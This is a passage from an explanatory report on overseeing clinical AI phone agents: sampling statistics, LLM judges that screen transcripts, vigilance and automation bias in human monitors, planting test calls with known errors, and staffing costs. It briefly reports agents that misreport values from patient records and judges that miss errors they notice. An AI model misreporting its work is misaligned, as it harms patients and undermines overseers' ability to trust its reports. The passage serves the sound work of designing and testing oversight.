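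These figures assume that reviewers notice every error they see. If they catch 70 percent of errors, 1,000 reviews have only about a 75 percent chance of revealing an error that occurs in one call out of 500. Laboratories that recheck cervical smears have long had this problem. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, most American laboratories reported finding well over 95 percent of abnormal smears, while large blinded studies put the figure at about 80 percent. The paper attributes the gap to the laboratories' rechecks, which missed most of the abnormalities.

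### Combining flagged and random calls

When monitors review flagged calls at a higher rate than others, dividing errors by reviews doesn't give the error rate for all calls. Suppose the example service flags 500 calls in a month, and the monitors review them all and find 25 errors. They also review a random 475 of the 9,500 unflagged calls, or one in 20, and find two errors. Each unflagged call in the sample stands for 20, so the two errors imply about 40 among all the unflagged calls.

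| Group | Calls | Reviewed | Errors found | Estimated errors | 95 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 500 | 500 | 25 | 25 | None, since monitors reviewed all of them |
| Unflagged | 9,500 | 475 | 2 | 40 | About 5 to 144 |
| All calls | 10,000 | 975 | 27 | 65 | About 30 to 169 |

The estimated error rate is 65 in 10,000, or 0.65 percent. Dividing the 27 errors by the 975 reviews would have given 2.8 percent, more than four times as high, because flagged calls make up a much larger share of the sample than of all calls.

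The table's figures suggest that the flags caught 25 of about 65 errors, or 38 percent, but the true share could be from about 15 to 84 percent. The service therefore can't yet tell whether its flags work well. If the monitors reviewed four times as many unflagged calls and found eight errors, the estimated number of errors missed by the flags would still be 40, but the range would shrink to about 17 to 79. The extra reviews would take 190 hours.

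*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) tested software that reviews patients' medicines. It sampled 100 patients with a positive safety indicator, 100 similarly complex patients without one, and 100 random patients without one. This mix provided plenty of failures to study but didn't resemble the real population, so the researchers estimated performance in practice from the random group alone, which had 95 usable cases. The software flagged 51 of these patients, and clinicians confirmed a problem in 46. They found no problems among the 44 patients the software passed. That is encouraging, but by the rule of three the software could still be missing a problem in nearly 7 percent of the patients it passes.

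### How long a fault can last

Sampling also takes time to reveal a new fault. Suppose an update makes the agent give the wrong fasting time to some patients, and monitors review a random 10 percent of calls. On average, they will first catch the fault on the tenth faulty call. If the fault occurs twice a week, that takes five weeks on average, with a 5 percent chance of taking more than 14 weeks. If it occurs 20 times a week, the average wait is half a week, with a 5 percent chance of waiting more than about ten days.

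Whether the error is common or rare, about nine patients on average get the wrong fasting time before the first one whose call a monitor opens. If the developers then take two weeks to fix the fault, another 40 patients will hear the common error, compared with four for the rare one.

The real wait may be longer. A single bad call can look like a one-off, and if monitors must see the rare fault twice before they recognise a pattern, the average wait doubles to ten weeks. If they notice the fault in only 70 percent of the calls where it occurs, even the first detection takes about seven weeks on average. Once someone has found a fault, though, staff can search all the transcripts for the same mistake and phone the patients affected, without waiting for more examples.

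One response is to review more calls. Poursoltan and colleagues list more frequent audits as one possible remedy when a model triggers actions that staff check only later. Reviewing 30 percent of calls would cut the average time before reviewers encounter the rare fault to less than two weeks.

Sampling measures how well the service performs, but it does not protect patients whose calls nobody reviews. If 20 patients get dangerous advice in a month and monitors review 10 percent of calls, the monitors will see about two of those cases. The other 18 or so patients must notice the error themselves or rely on the next nurse they see to catch it.

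A review can find a serious problem too late to help the patient. One jAImes user wrote about suicide shortly after a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease, and the chatbot offered no crisis contacts. Reviewers found the conversation, but the screening model had run only after the 129 days were over, and nobody could contact the user because the service was anonymous. The review led to a stronger crisis protocol, which could help only later users. If one wrong sentence could kill a patient, the service should promptly review every call of that kind or require prior approval.

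### Having a second model read every transcript

A second language model could read every transcript soon after the call and pick out the ones that people should review. Unlike a sample, this gives every patient some chance of a correction. Researchers call a model that grades another model's work an LLM judge. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes one that rated a summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about ten minutes.

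Hippocratic AI already scores every call this way, according to *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale*. The company trained its automated raters on clinicians' labels to assess qualities such as tone, coherence, empathy, use of clarifying questions and compliance with policy. This shows that a company can score a very large number of calls, but the paper gives no accuracy figure for the raters and doesn't describe using them to choose calls for people to review. It describes a separate retrospective review of transcripts, escalation logs, incident reports and confirmed safety events.

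The paper also reports that the agent escalated 0.77 percent of connected calls in August 2025, down from 3.4 percent in June. The drop could mean that the agent had stopped escalating calls unnecessarily or that it was missing more emergencies. Hippocratic AI reports that escalation errors also fell from 0.32 to 0.07 percent between the two versions of its system, which supports the first explanation. To determine which explanation applies, another service would need to review a random sample of the calls its agent didn't escalate.

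A judge's flags become less reliable as errors become rarer. The Mayo Clinic judge in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* caught 322 of 357 incorrect responses and wrongly flagged 50 of 928 correct ones, so 87 percent of its flags were right. But the assistant it judged was wrong in 28 percent of interactions, counting incomplete and missing answers as wrong. If the judge performed equally well in the example service and 1 percent of 10,000 calls contained an error, it would catch about 90 of the 100 errors and wrongly flag about 530 good calls, so only about one flag in seven would be right.

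Reviewing the flagged calls could still be worthwhile. Monitors would need about 83 hours and could find up to 90 errors, compared with about six from random review in the same time.

### Checking the judge

The judge in this example would miss about ten errors among the almost 9,400 calls it passed. A random sample of 475 of those calls has about a 60 percent chance of containing none of the ten. By the rule of three, a sample with no errors would still be consistent with about 60 missed errors, in which case the judge would have caught only 60 percent of all errors. Finding no errors in a small random sample therefore doesn't prove that the judge is good, although such a sample can reveal a bad one.

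*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a large check of this kind. Several of its authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes the mental health chatbot Ash. A judge screened 20,000 real conversations four times each for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In the first 10,000, clinicians reviewed every conversation that the judge had flagged at least once and Ash's safety classifier had missed. This produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so in the second 10,000 they reviewed only conversations with at least three flags. In total, they confirmed 80 cases that the classifier had missed. Ash had provided crisis resources anyway in 77 of them.

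Clinicians then reviewed 600 random conversations without knowing what the judge had decided, a precaution that other services should copy. Six of the conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the judge had flagged all six. With so few cases, the judge's true sensitivity could be as low as 54 percent. If one in 100 conversations contains such content, clinicians would have to read about 10,000 random conversations to test the judge on 100 cases.

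Ash had provided crisis resources in all six cases. Zero failures in 600 conversations puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.5 percent, or up to 100 failures in the full 20,000. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that a sample of this size could miss rarer failures. The users had agreed to share their data for research, and other users may behave differently.

### Which errors judges miss

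LLM judges detect some kinds of errors better than others. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted 416 errors in logs of agents working with simulated health records. The errors included tenfold changes in dose, orders for the wrong patient and skipped laboratory checks. Six open-weight models judged the faulty logs and the correct originals separately. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they couldn't tell faulty logs from correct ones, and they flagged 56 percent of the correct ones.

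With the full log, including the data the agent had retrieved, a majority of the judges caught 87 percent of the errors, but only 35 percent of the cases in which the agent misreported a value from the record. In nine of 40 "safe" verdicts reviewed, the judge acknowledged in its explanation that the value contradicted the record. Showing the judges the agent's reasoning made them worse at catching these errors. A judge that screens phone calls should therefore get the chart and the action log as well as the transcript, but probably not the agent's reasoning.

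Omissions are even harder for LLM judges to detect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges would score altered clinical notes below the intact versions. Eight judge designs did so 79 to 94 percent of the time when a fact had been added or changed, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when a fact had been removed, where guessing would give 50 percent. The problem may be worse in phone calls, because a question the agent never asked leaves nothing in the transcript to compare with.

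Judges show the same weakness when assessing answers to patients' questions. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that judges were little better than chance at recognising incomplete answers. To catch 90 percent of them, clinicians would have had to review at least 90 percent of all the answers, so the judges would have saved almost no work. When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reason only a quarter of the time.

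A judge can also overlook a whole category of behaviour. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) measured how often models gave in to simulated emergency patients. A panel of three judges agreed almost perfectly with two physicians on whether the model had given in. But one physician labelled 5 percent of the 95 conversations as avoidance and the other labelled 11 percent, while the panel never used that label. A service that checks only overall agreement could miss this.

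Some evidence is more favourable. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents that talk to patients, the judge's scores were within one point of clinicians' scores in 79 to 93 percent of ratings, depending on the quality rated. On clinical safety, the judge was on average almost a point stricter than the clinicians. For screening, a judge that is too strict is safer than one that is too lenient, but it gives monitors more calls to review.

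### Asking the judge better questions

Model judges seem to do better when they answer narrow factual questions. One of the judges in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) called for a crisis resource in 55 of 65 chatbot replies that already contained one. When asked only to extract facts from the replies, the same model found the resource in 54 of those 55.

Fox and colleagues improved the detection of omissions in a similar way, by having the model list the facts established in the consultation and then check whether each appeared in the note. One version caught 37 percent of the notes with a missing fact and wrongly flagged 6 percent of the intact ones. Another caught 25 percent and wrongly flagged 3 percent.

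A phone service could therefore replace "Was this call safe?" with questions taken from its own rules, such as whether the patient mentioned new dizziness, whether the agent asked when it started, and whether the log contains an alert to a nurse. Software can answer the last question without a language model. In the study by Ghafouri, combining the judges' majority vote with a rule-based checker raised detection from 87 to 97 percent.

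*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) also found that a hybrid approach detected errors in a mental health chatbot's replies better than LLM judges alone, which had an F1 score of 0.169. The researchers used a language model to extract clinically relevant features from the replies and trained a conventional classifier on them. The classifier's F1 scores were 0.717 for hallucinations and 0.637 for omissions.

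Even a good judge depends on an accurate transcript. *WER is Unaware* (2025) tested whether a judge could rate how much speech-recognition errors change the clinical meaning of what a patient said. The judge agreed with the reference label in 90 percent of 50 cases and was weakest on errors with a minor effect. But a judge that reads only the transcript can't detect when the software has transcribed a dose incorrectly, so monitors should listen to the recordings of the randomly chosen calls.

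Many of the judges in these studies are smaller or older than the best models of late 2026, so a service may get better results with a newer one. The service can check this by comparing the judge with the service's own monitors on a random sample. It should repeat the comparison whenever the agent, the judge or the judge's instructions change, because a new version may miss different errors.

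## How monitors miss errors and how to test them

Comparing an LLM judge with a service's own monitors shows where they disagree, but not how many errors both miss. Monitors get tired, overlook errors they rarely see, and tend to trust a machine's output. A service can test its monitors by planting calls with known errors among the real ones and counting how many they catch.

### Attention fades during a long watch

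*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* traces vigilance research to 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned to find out why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. In his clock test, people watched a clock hand for more than two hours and reported rare irregularities in its movement. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for that long. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 percent during only 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

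Psychologists still don't agree on why this happens (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026, *Advances in vigilance research*). *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes two possibilities. The observer may become worse at telling a signal from everything else, or may need to be surer before reporting one. A tired nurse might fail to hear a wrong dose, or might hear something odd and not report it. A break seems better for the first problem, and a clearer stop criterion for the second.

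Fading attention matters most in live supervision. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A live phone call is closer to those experiments because the monitor hears each sentence only once, while a reviewer can reread a transcript. At eight minutes a call, a monitor in the example service would reach the half-hour mark during the fourth call.

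Watching a machine that almost always works also makes it harder to take over when it fails. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* describes how passive supervisors can have trouble understanding what went wrong and choosing what to do. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis which found that with more automation, people had less work and routine performance improved, but they understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. A nurse who has listened passively for an hour may press the button in time but not remember what the patient said about their medicines. Asking monitors to note each patient's main facts during the call might help by giving them something to do.

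### People overlook what they rarely see

The best clinical evidence on rare errors comes from mammography. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3 to about 1 percent. The 14 radiologists missed 30 percent of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed a cancer, and missed only 12 percent. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed, so those seven were clearly visible.

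The laboratory session also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less motivated. Experiments that varied how often the target appeared also support their explanation. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* cites an experiment in which people missed 7 percent of targets when 50 percent of displays contained a target, 16 percent when 10 percent did, and 30 percent when 1 percent did.

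*Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* describes research suggesting that people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner and inspect less of each image. A nurse who has read 200 faultless transcripts may likewise start skimming. These experiments used images, so it is uncertain how strong this low-prevalence effect is for transcripts. But it probably affects transcript review too, since mammograms, like transcripts, stay in view for as long as the reader wants. Live monitors face equally rare errors and have less time to notice them.

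The effect could also distort a service's estimate of how well its flags work. In the earlier example, monitors found errors in 5 percent of the flagged calls and 0.4 percent of the randomly chosen unflagged ones. If monitors read the unflagged calls less thoroughly because errors are rare there, they will miss a larger share of the errors in those calls, and the flags will look better than they are.

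### People defer to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's recommendations and disregard evidence against them. The study closest to reviewing a patient-facing agent is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, summarised in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Twenty primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one corrected all four. Yet 90 percent of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy.

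The rarity of errors can't explain much of this, because more than one draft in five was faulty. Reviewers might do even worse in a real service with far fewer errors. All the drafts came from an AI, so the study can't show whether the physicians would have been more careful with a colleague's. Fox and colleagues report from the same research that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Human reviewers may therefore not share the LLM judges' particular weakness with omissions, although these physicians were poor at finding both.

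A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that wrong advice itself worsens physicians' diagnostic reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 percent for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

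Since both groups received the same advice on the other three cases, the loss on the three faulty ones was probably about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of physicians in both groups looked at the advice, though they didn't have to. The trial tested doctors making a diagnosis, whereas a monitor reviewing a call has the narrower job of looking for mistakes. That may make monitors more suspicious, at least at first.

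An AI's good record can make people less suspicious of its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent. Senior monitors would therefore catch more errors, but they would still miss many.

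*Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions that the studies it found had not directly tested whether fluent language makes people more deferential, although this is plausible. People may also defer more when an answer is harder to check, as they did in research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. This is another reason to give monitors the chart along with the transcript.

People can also check an agent's work and still miss its errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent that sometimes produced code with hidden defects. When they missed a defect, they were often still highly confident. Their checks were too general to expose it. A nurse who reads a transcript for anything odd may miss a wrong dose in the same way, so comparing each dose with the chart is a better test.

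Some results are more encouraging. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an AI draft described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the passage, and the least experienced left it in. Reviewers probably notice garbled words and invented procedures more easily than a wrong but plausible dose.

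Automation bias can affect both live supervision and transcript review, but the experiments more closely resemble transcript review because participants had the advice in front of them and time to check it. The experiments mostly tested physicians. There appears to be no comparable trial of nurses reviewing a phone agent's calls, although nurses would do much of this work.

### What missed errors do to the arithmetic

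Suppose a share *p* of calls contains an error and reviewer sensitivity, the share of errors that monitors notice, is *s*. Each randomly chosen review then reveals an error with probability *ps* instead of *p*, so after *n* clean reviews the rule-of-three bound on the error rate becomes about

3 / (n × s)

After 250 clean reviews, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.2 percent if monitors notice every error and 2.4 percent if they notice half. In the example service, those bounds correspond to 120 and 240 bad calls a month. If monitors notice half the errors, lowering the bound to 1.2 percent would take another 250 clean reviews, or 33 more hours.

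The table applies the formula to published results. Fox and colleagues collected the figures for omissions.

| Reviewers and task | Share of errors noticed | Bound after 250 clean reviews |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physicians checking AI-drafted messages | 33% | 3.6% |
| Clinicians checking for omissions with the source beside them | 50% | 2.4% |
| Radiologists looking for missing words | 62% on average, from 42% to 92% | 1.9% |
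| Radiologists reading planted mammograms in the clinic | 70% | 1.7% |
| Radiologists reading the same mammograms in the laboratory | 88% | 1.4% |

None of these people were reviewing a phone agent's calls, so a service shouldn't use any of these figures as its own. But the figures do show that it is unrealistic to assume reviewers are perfect. For example, the 3 percent upper bound from AMIE's 100 chats without a stop becomes 6 percent if the supervisors would have recognised only half of the chats that needed stopping.

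An average detection rate can hide kinds of error that monitors usually miss. Suppose monitors notice 90 percent of wrong arrival times but only 20 percent of the questions that an agent should have asked and didn't. After 250 clean reviews, the upper bound on the error rate is 1.3 percent for wrong times and 6 percent for missing questions. If monitors never notice a certain kind of error, no number of clean reviews can put an upper bound on its rate.

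The same correction applies when monitors find some errors. The earlier estimate of 65 errors in 10,000 calls becomes 130 if monitors notice only half of the errors in the calls they review.

### Planting calls with known errors

Evans and colleagues suggested making their method of planting test mammograms part of routine quality audits. They gave each planted mammogram a fictitious name, date of birth and record number, attached a suitable history, and blocked it from official reporting. The radiologists had all consented to the study in advance, but none reported recognising a planted case. The software identified a case as planted only when a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report on it.

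A phone service could do something similar:

1. Take a real call that two reviewers have passed, and replace anything that could identify the patient.
2. Change one thing. The agent might give a wrong dose, skip a follow-up question or fail to alert a nurse. Because the agent's voice is synthetic, the service can generate the altered sentence in the same voice.
3. Have a clinician confirm that the error is real, that it matters, and that the rest of the call is sound.
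4. Put the call into the normal review queue with a matching chart and log. Tell monitors that planted calls exist, but not which ones they are.
5. Reveal the test when the monitor submits the form, before anyone tries to phone a patient who doesn't exist.
6. Record the results separately for each kind of error and level of severity.

The third step is difficult. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove a fact completely from a clinical note, 55 of 126 attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. They also used language models to audit 98 clinicians' reference notes, and every one differed materially from its transcript. Staff therefore can't assume that a call is free of errors because it came from a trusted source.

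The service should also plant unaltered calls, because a monitor who flags every call will catch every planted error but be useless as a reviewer. *Beyond detection rate* warns that detection rates alone don't show how readily a person reports a signal. The service can pair each altered call with its original, as Ghafouri did with agents' logs. A different monitor should review the original, because the same monitor might remember the call.

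Planted errors should be rare, because monitors who expect them will read more carefully than usual. If monitors review 500 random calls a month and 0.5 percent contain a real error, adding five faulty calls a month would raise the share of faulty calls to about 1.5 percent. If the monitors caught 35 of the 50 errors planted over ten months, the estimate of *s* would be 70 percent, with a 95 percent range of about 55 to 82 percent. A cautious service would use 55 percent, which makes the bound after 250 clean reviews 2.2 percent.

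The planted cases are enough to judge the team but not each radiologist, because each of the 14 saw only about eight. Ranking individuals on so few cases would be unfair and might encourage them to hunt for the planted ones.

Live supervision has to be tested differently, because nobody should plant a dangerous instruction in a conversation with a real patient. An actor can play the patient while the agent follows an altered script. The test measures whether the monitor interrupts, how quickly, and whether the correction is right. Another monitor has to cover the real patients during the test.

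Planting errors measures how well monitors review, but it may not help them review better. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases gave no better sensitivity than having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect in the laboratory. The only one that worked gave people occasional bursts of frequent targets and told them whether they had answered correctly, but it also produced more false alarms.

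A service could try this by starting each review session with a short practice batch in which several calls contain errors, and giving the monitor the answers. The practice calls shouldn't count towards *s*, because monitors expect errors in them.

### What a high agreement rate means

A 99 percent pass rate may mean that the agent is good or that the monitors are inattentive. Staff can find out which by planting calls with known correct answers among those the monitors review.

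Suppose two clinics each use a phone agent. In both, monitors pass 99 percent of a random sample of calls, and a senior clinician confirms errors in the other 1 percent. Each clinic then plants 20 faulty calls.

| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Calls that monitors passed | 99% | 99% |
| Planted errors that monitors caught | 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Estimated true error rate | 1.25% | 6.7% |
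| Estimated bad calls in 10,000 | 125 | 667 |

Each estimate is the confirmed 1 percent divided by the share of planted errors that monitors caught. Twenty planted calls give only rough estimates, but the 95 percent range for *s* implies an error rate of at most 1.8 percent at Clinic A and at least 2.6 percent at Clinic B, leaving aside the uncertainty in the 1 percent. Clinic B has the worse agent, which its agreement rate did not show.

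The comparison is valid only if the planted errors are about as hard to notice as the real ones. If Clinic A planted absurd doses and Clinic B planted subtle omissions, the result would be weak evidence about their agents. Clinics can reduce this problem by planting copies of errors that their own agents have made.

### Other safeguards

Blinded second reviews can measure sensitivity as well as settle disagreements. Suppose one nurse finds 12 errors in a batch of calls and another finds 10, with 6 errors on both lists. The first nurse caught 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a sensitivity of 60 percent, and the second caught 6 of the first's 12, or 50 percent. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6, or 20 errors. Together they found 16, so both probably missed another 4.

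This estimate assumes that one nurse's misses are unrelated to the other's. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader makes care safer only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons. Two nurses who read the same faulty transcript will probably miss the same errors, which would make the true total higher than 20. One of them should therefore listen to the recording.

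With a fixed amount of review time, monitors find more errors by reviewing more calls once than by reviewing fewer calls twice. If 1 percent of calls contain an error and each monitor notices half of those errors, 500 single reviews will find 2.5 errors on average. Giving 250 calls two independent reviews takes as long and finds fewer than two. A service whose main aim is to estimate the error rate should therefore review only a small share of calls twice, to measure *s*. The extra protection may still justify two reviews of calls where an error could seriously harm the patient.

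Research on vigilance supports limiting how long monitors watch live calls continuously. Half an hour would be a reasonable first limit, after which the monitor could do other work. But the experiments used clocks and other monotonous displays, not conversations with patients, so the right limit for phone calls may be longer or shorter. A service can find out when its own monitors begin to miss more errors by planting errors early and late in review sessions and running tests with actors early and late in live shifts.

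Monitors can also record their own judgement before seeing the agent's. A pharmacist might read a patient's record, write down whether to renew a prescription, and only then open the agent's decision. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends keeping the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and examining changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. It describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8 percent of the time before they saw the AI's result and 69.2 percent afterwards. Individual records are needed to tell whether an average stayed this flat because nobody changed their mind or because good and bad changes cancelled out.

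There is less evidence that writing a judgement down first prevents errors. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which cognitive forcing, a related remedy that teaches people to stop and question their first impression, failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. Recording a judgement first also repeats part of the agent's work, so a service may want to reserve it for a sample of cases.

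Warnings and visual cues have had mixed results. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93 percent of people who received a warning later said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6 percent of the others, but this doesn't show how many errors each person caught. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a stronger intervention in a randomised trial of 72 physicians. Those who saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three language models, scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

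The trial can't show which cue helped. A traffic light of this kind in a phone service might stay green when the agent had left something out, because LLM judges are weak at detecting omissions. A clearer screen may not solve the problem either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display of an agent's work. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

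The review software can log how long each review takes and how often the monitor agrees with the agent. Poursoltan and colleagues suggest using such timings to estimate workload, but the timings can also reveal reviews too short to be thorough, such as when a monitor passes an eight-minute recording after 90 seconds. If agreement rises while review times fall, that is a good reason to plant more calls. Making monitors wait before they can press "pass" is unlikely to help, since forcing people to respond more slowly didn't work in the laboratory.

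## Staffing the oversight and what it costs

Watching calls, reading transcripts and answering escalations all take staff time, which a service can estimate with a short formula. Choosing the inputs is harder, because few organisations have measured how long monitoring takes or how often patients need a human.

### The workload formula

Monthly hours = interactions × (share reviewed × minutes per review + share escalated × minutes per escalation) / 60

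The table applies this to the example service, with its 10,000 eight-minute calls a month. It assumes that a monitor needs four minutes to read a transcript and complete the form, the agent escalates 5 percent of calls, each escalation takes ten minutes, and a full-time monitor has 130 working hours a month. All these figures are invented.

| Work | Calls and minutes | Hours a month | Full-time staff |
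| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Live supervision, one monitor per call | 10,000 × 8 | 1,333 | 10.3 |
| Reading every transcript | 10,000 × 4 | 667 | 5.1 |
| Reading a 10 percent sample | 1,000 × 4 | 67 | 0.5 |
| Answering escalations | 500 × 10 | 83 | 0.6 |

Escalations take more time than the sampled reviews, so a manager who reviews fewer calls to save hours is cutting the smaller part of the workload. The estimate of four minutes per call is also optimistic, because a monitor who listens to the whole recording needs at least eight. At eight minutes, the 10 percent sample takes 133 hours, or one full-time post.

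The formula leaves out the time staff spend waiting for escalations. If the agent phones patients 12 hours a day, every day, somebody must be available to take escalations for 365 hours a month. That requires 2.8 full-time staff, although escalations would keep them busy less than a quarter of the time. They could read the sample between escalations, but they might lose their place whenever a patient needs them. A service that only makes outgoing calls could save money by calling only on weekdays from nine to five. Keeping one nurse on duty for those hours takes about 1.3 full-time posts.

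Close supervision is affordable if it is brief. WellSpan, a health system in Pennsylvania, had a nurse on the line for the first 100 calls by its agent Ana, then had a nurse review each of the next thousand within a few hours, according to PSQH's *Why Your AI Should Be Talking to Patients You Don’t See*. At the example service's rates, both stages together would take about 80 hours. But even if none of the first 100 calls had a serious problem, the true rate could still be one in 33, so the later nurse reviews mattered more than the live supervision.

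### One monitor, several conversations

Live supervision needs fewer staff if each monitor watches several conversations. Hospitals already do something similar for patients at risk of falling. At UCHealth in Colorado, technicians watch these patients on video and speak to anyone who tries to get out of bed alone. *UCHealth's virtual health center* reports that UCHealth could watch 144 patients at once by July 2023, and that it learned over time to assign more patients to each technician.

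A monitor watching several sleeping patients on a screen can easily spot one climbing out of bed. Monitoring several voice agents is harder because an agent can state a wrong dose in a second, and nobody can follow four conversations at once. The monitor would have to skim live transcripts or wait for software to raise an alarm, and would miss more of what someone listening to a single conversation might catch. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes this as a shift from detailed supervision to deciding which agents deserve scrutiny.

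The monitor may also be busy when a second patient needs help. Suppose a monitor watches *k* calls, a new call starts whenever one ends, 5 percent of calls need help, and helping takes ten minutes. While the monitor helps one patient, the other calls produce an average of

x = (k − 1) × 10 × 0.05 / 8

further requests. For every request the monitor answers, *x* others arrive while the monitor is busy, so the share of patients who find the monitor busy is x / (1 + x). This assumes that a colleague takes those requests and that they don't form a queue.

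| Calls watched by each monitor | Full-time staff for watching alone | Patients who need help but find the monitor busy | Number a month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10.3 | None | 0 |
| 2 | 5.1 | 6% | 29 |
| 4 | 2.6 | 16% | 79 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 36% | 180 |

Two changes reduce these collisions. The software can wait to place new calls until the monitor is free, which lowers the rate for four calls per monitor from 16 to about 7 percent. This works only for outgoing calls. Monitors can also share their calls. If three monitors jointly watch 12 calls, only about 2 percent of patients who need help find all three busy. However, the monitor who steps in may know nothing about the conversation and need a minute to read it.

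Two patients will still sometimes need the monitor at the same time, so the service needs a rule for those cases. The monitor could take the more dangerous case while the agent tells the other patient that a nurse is coming, gives no more clinical advice, and stays on the line. If the waiting patient might be having a heart attack, the agent should direct them to emergency services immediately.

Monitors can help only the patients the software flags. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews a randomised trial at an outpatient reception where patients mostly talked to a voice chatbot and a nurse intervened when the software detected uncertainty. The trial analysed 2,164 patients. The chatbot group was more satisfied than the group who saw only a nurse (3.91 against 3.39), and fewer of them had to repeat questions.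 But the software failed to flag six of the 40 responses that reviewers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful. If the example service missed the same share, 75 of the 500 patients who needed help each month would not get it, however many monitors were free.

### What services have measured

The best figures on follow-up work come from Sofiya, Mount Sinai's agent, which phones patients the day before a cardiac catheterisation, in which a doctor guides a thin tube through a blood vessel to the heart. *Utilizing an AI-assisted virtual agent for pre-procedural patient calling* (Kini, Vengrenyuk and colleagues, 2026) covers the first 90 days, from January to April 2025. Nurses checked the transcripts, and the 806 calls ended as follows.

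| Outcome | Calls | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No callback needed after the nurse's review | 295 | 37% |
| Nurse made a short call to clarify something | 303 | 38% |
| Converted to a call by a human | 98 | 12% |
| Incomplete, because of the patient or a system error | 110 | 14% |

Staff therefore spoke to the patient after or instead of the agent in half of the cases. Most patients whose calls were incomplete presumably needed a call too, which would raise the share to as much as 63 percent. These figures are from an early period, and the share of calls that needed no callback rose to about 43 percent in the following three months. But if half of the example service's calls needed ten minutes of a nurse's time, follow-up would take 833 hours a month, ten times the assumed 83 and more than reading every transcript would take.

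Not every agent creates this much follow-up. At the 0.77 percent escalation rate that Hippocratic AI reported, escalations would take the example service only 13 hours a month. The rules probably account for as much of the difference as the software does. At Mount Sinai, the agent may not give medication advice, and a registered nurse must review and sign off on every call. Many of the callbacks therefore result from the hospital's caution, and a hospital that escalates less doesn't necessarily have a better agent.

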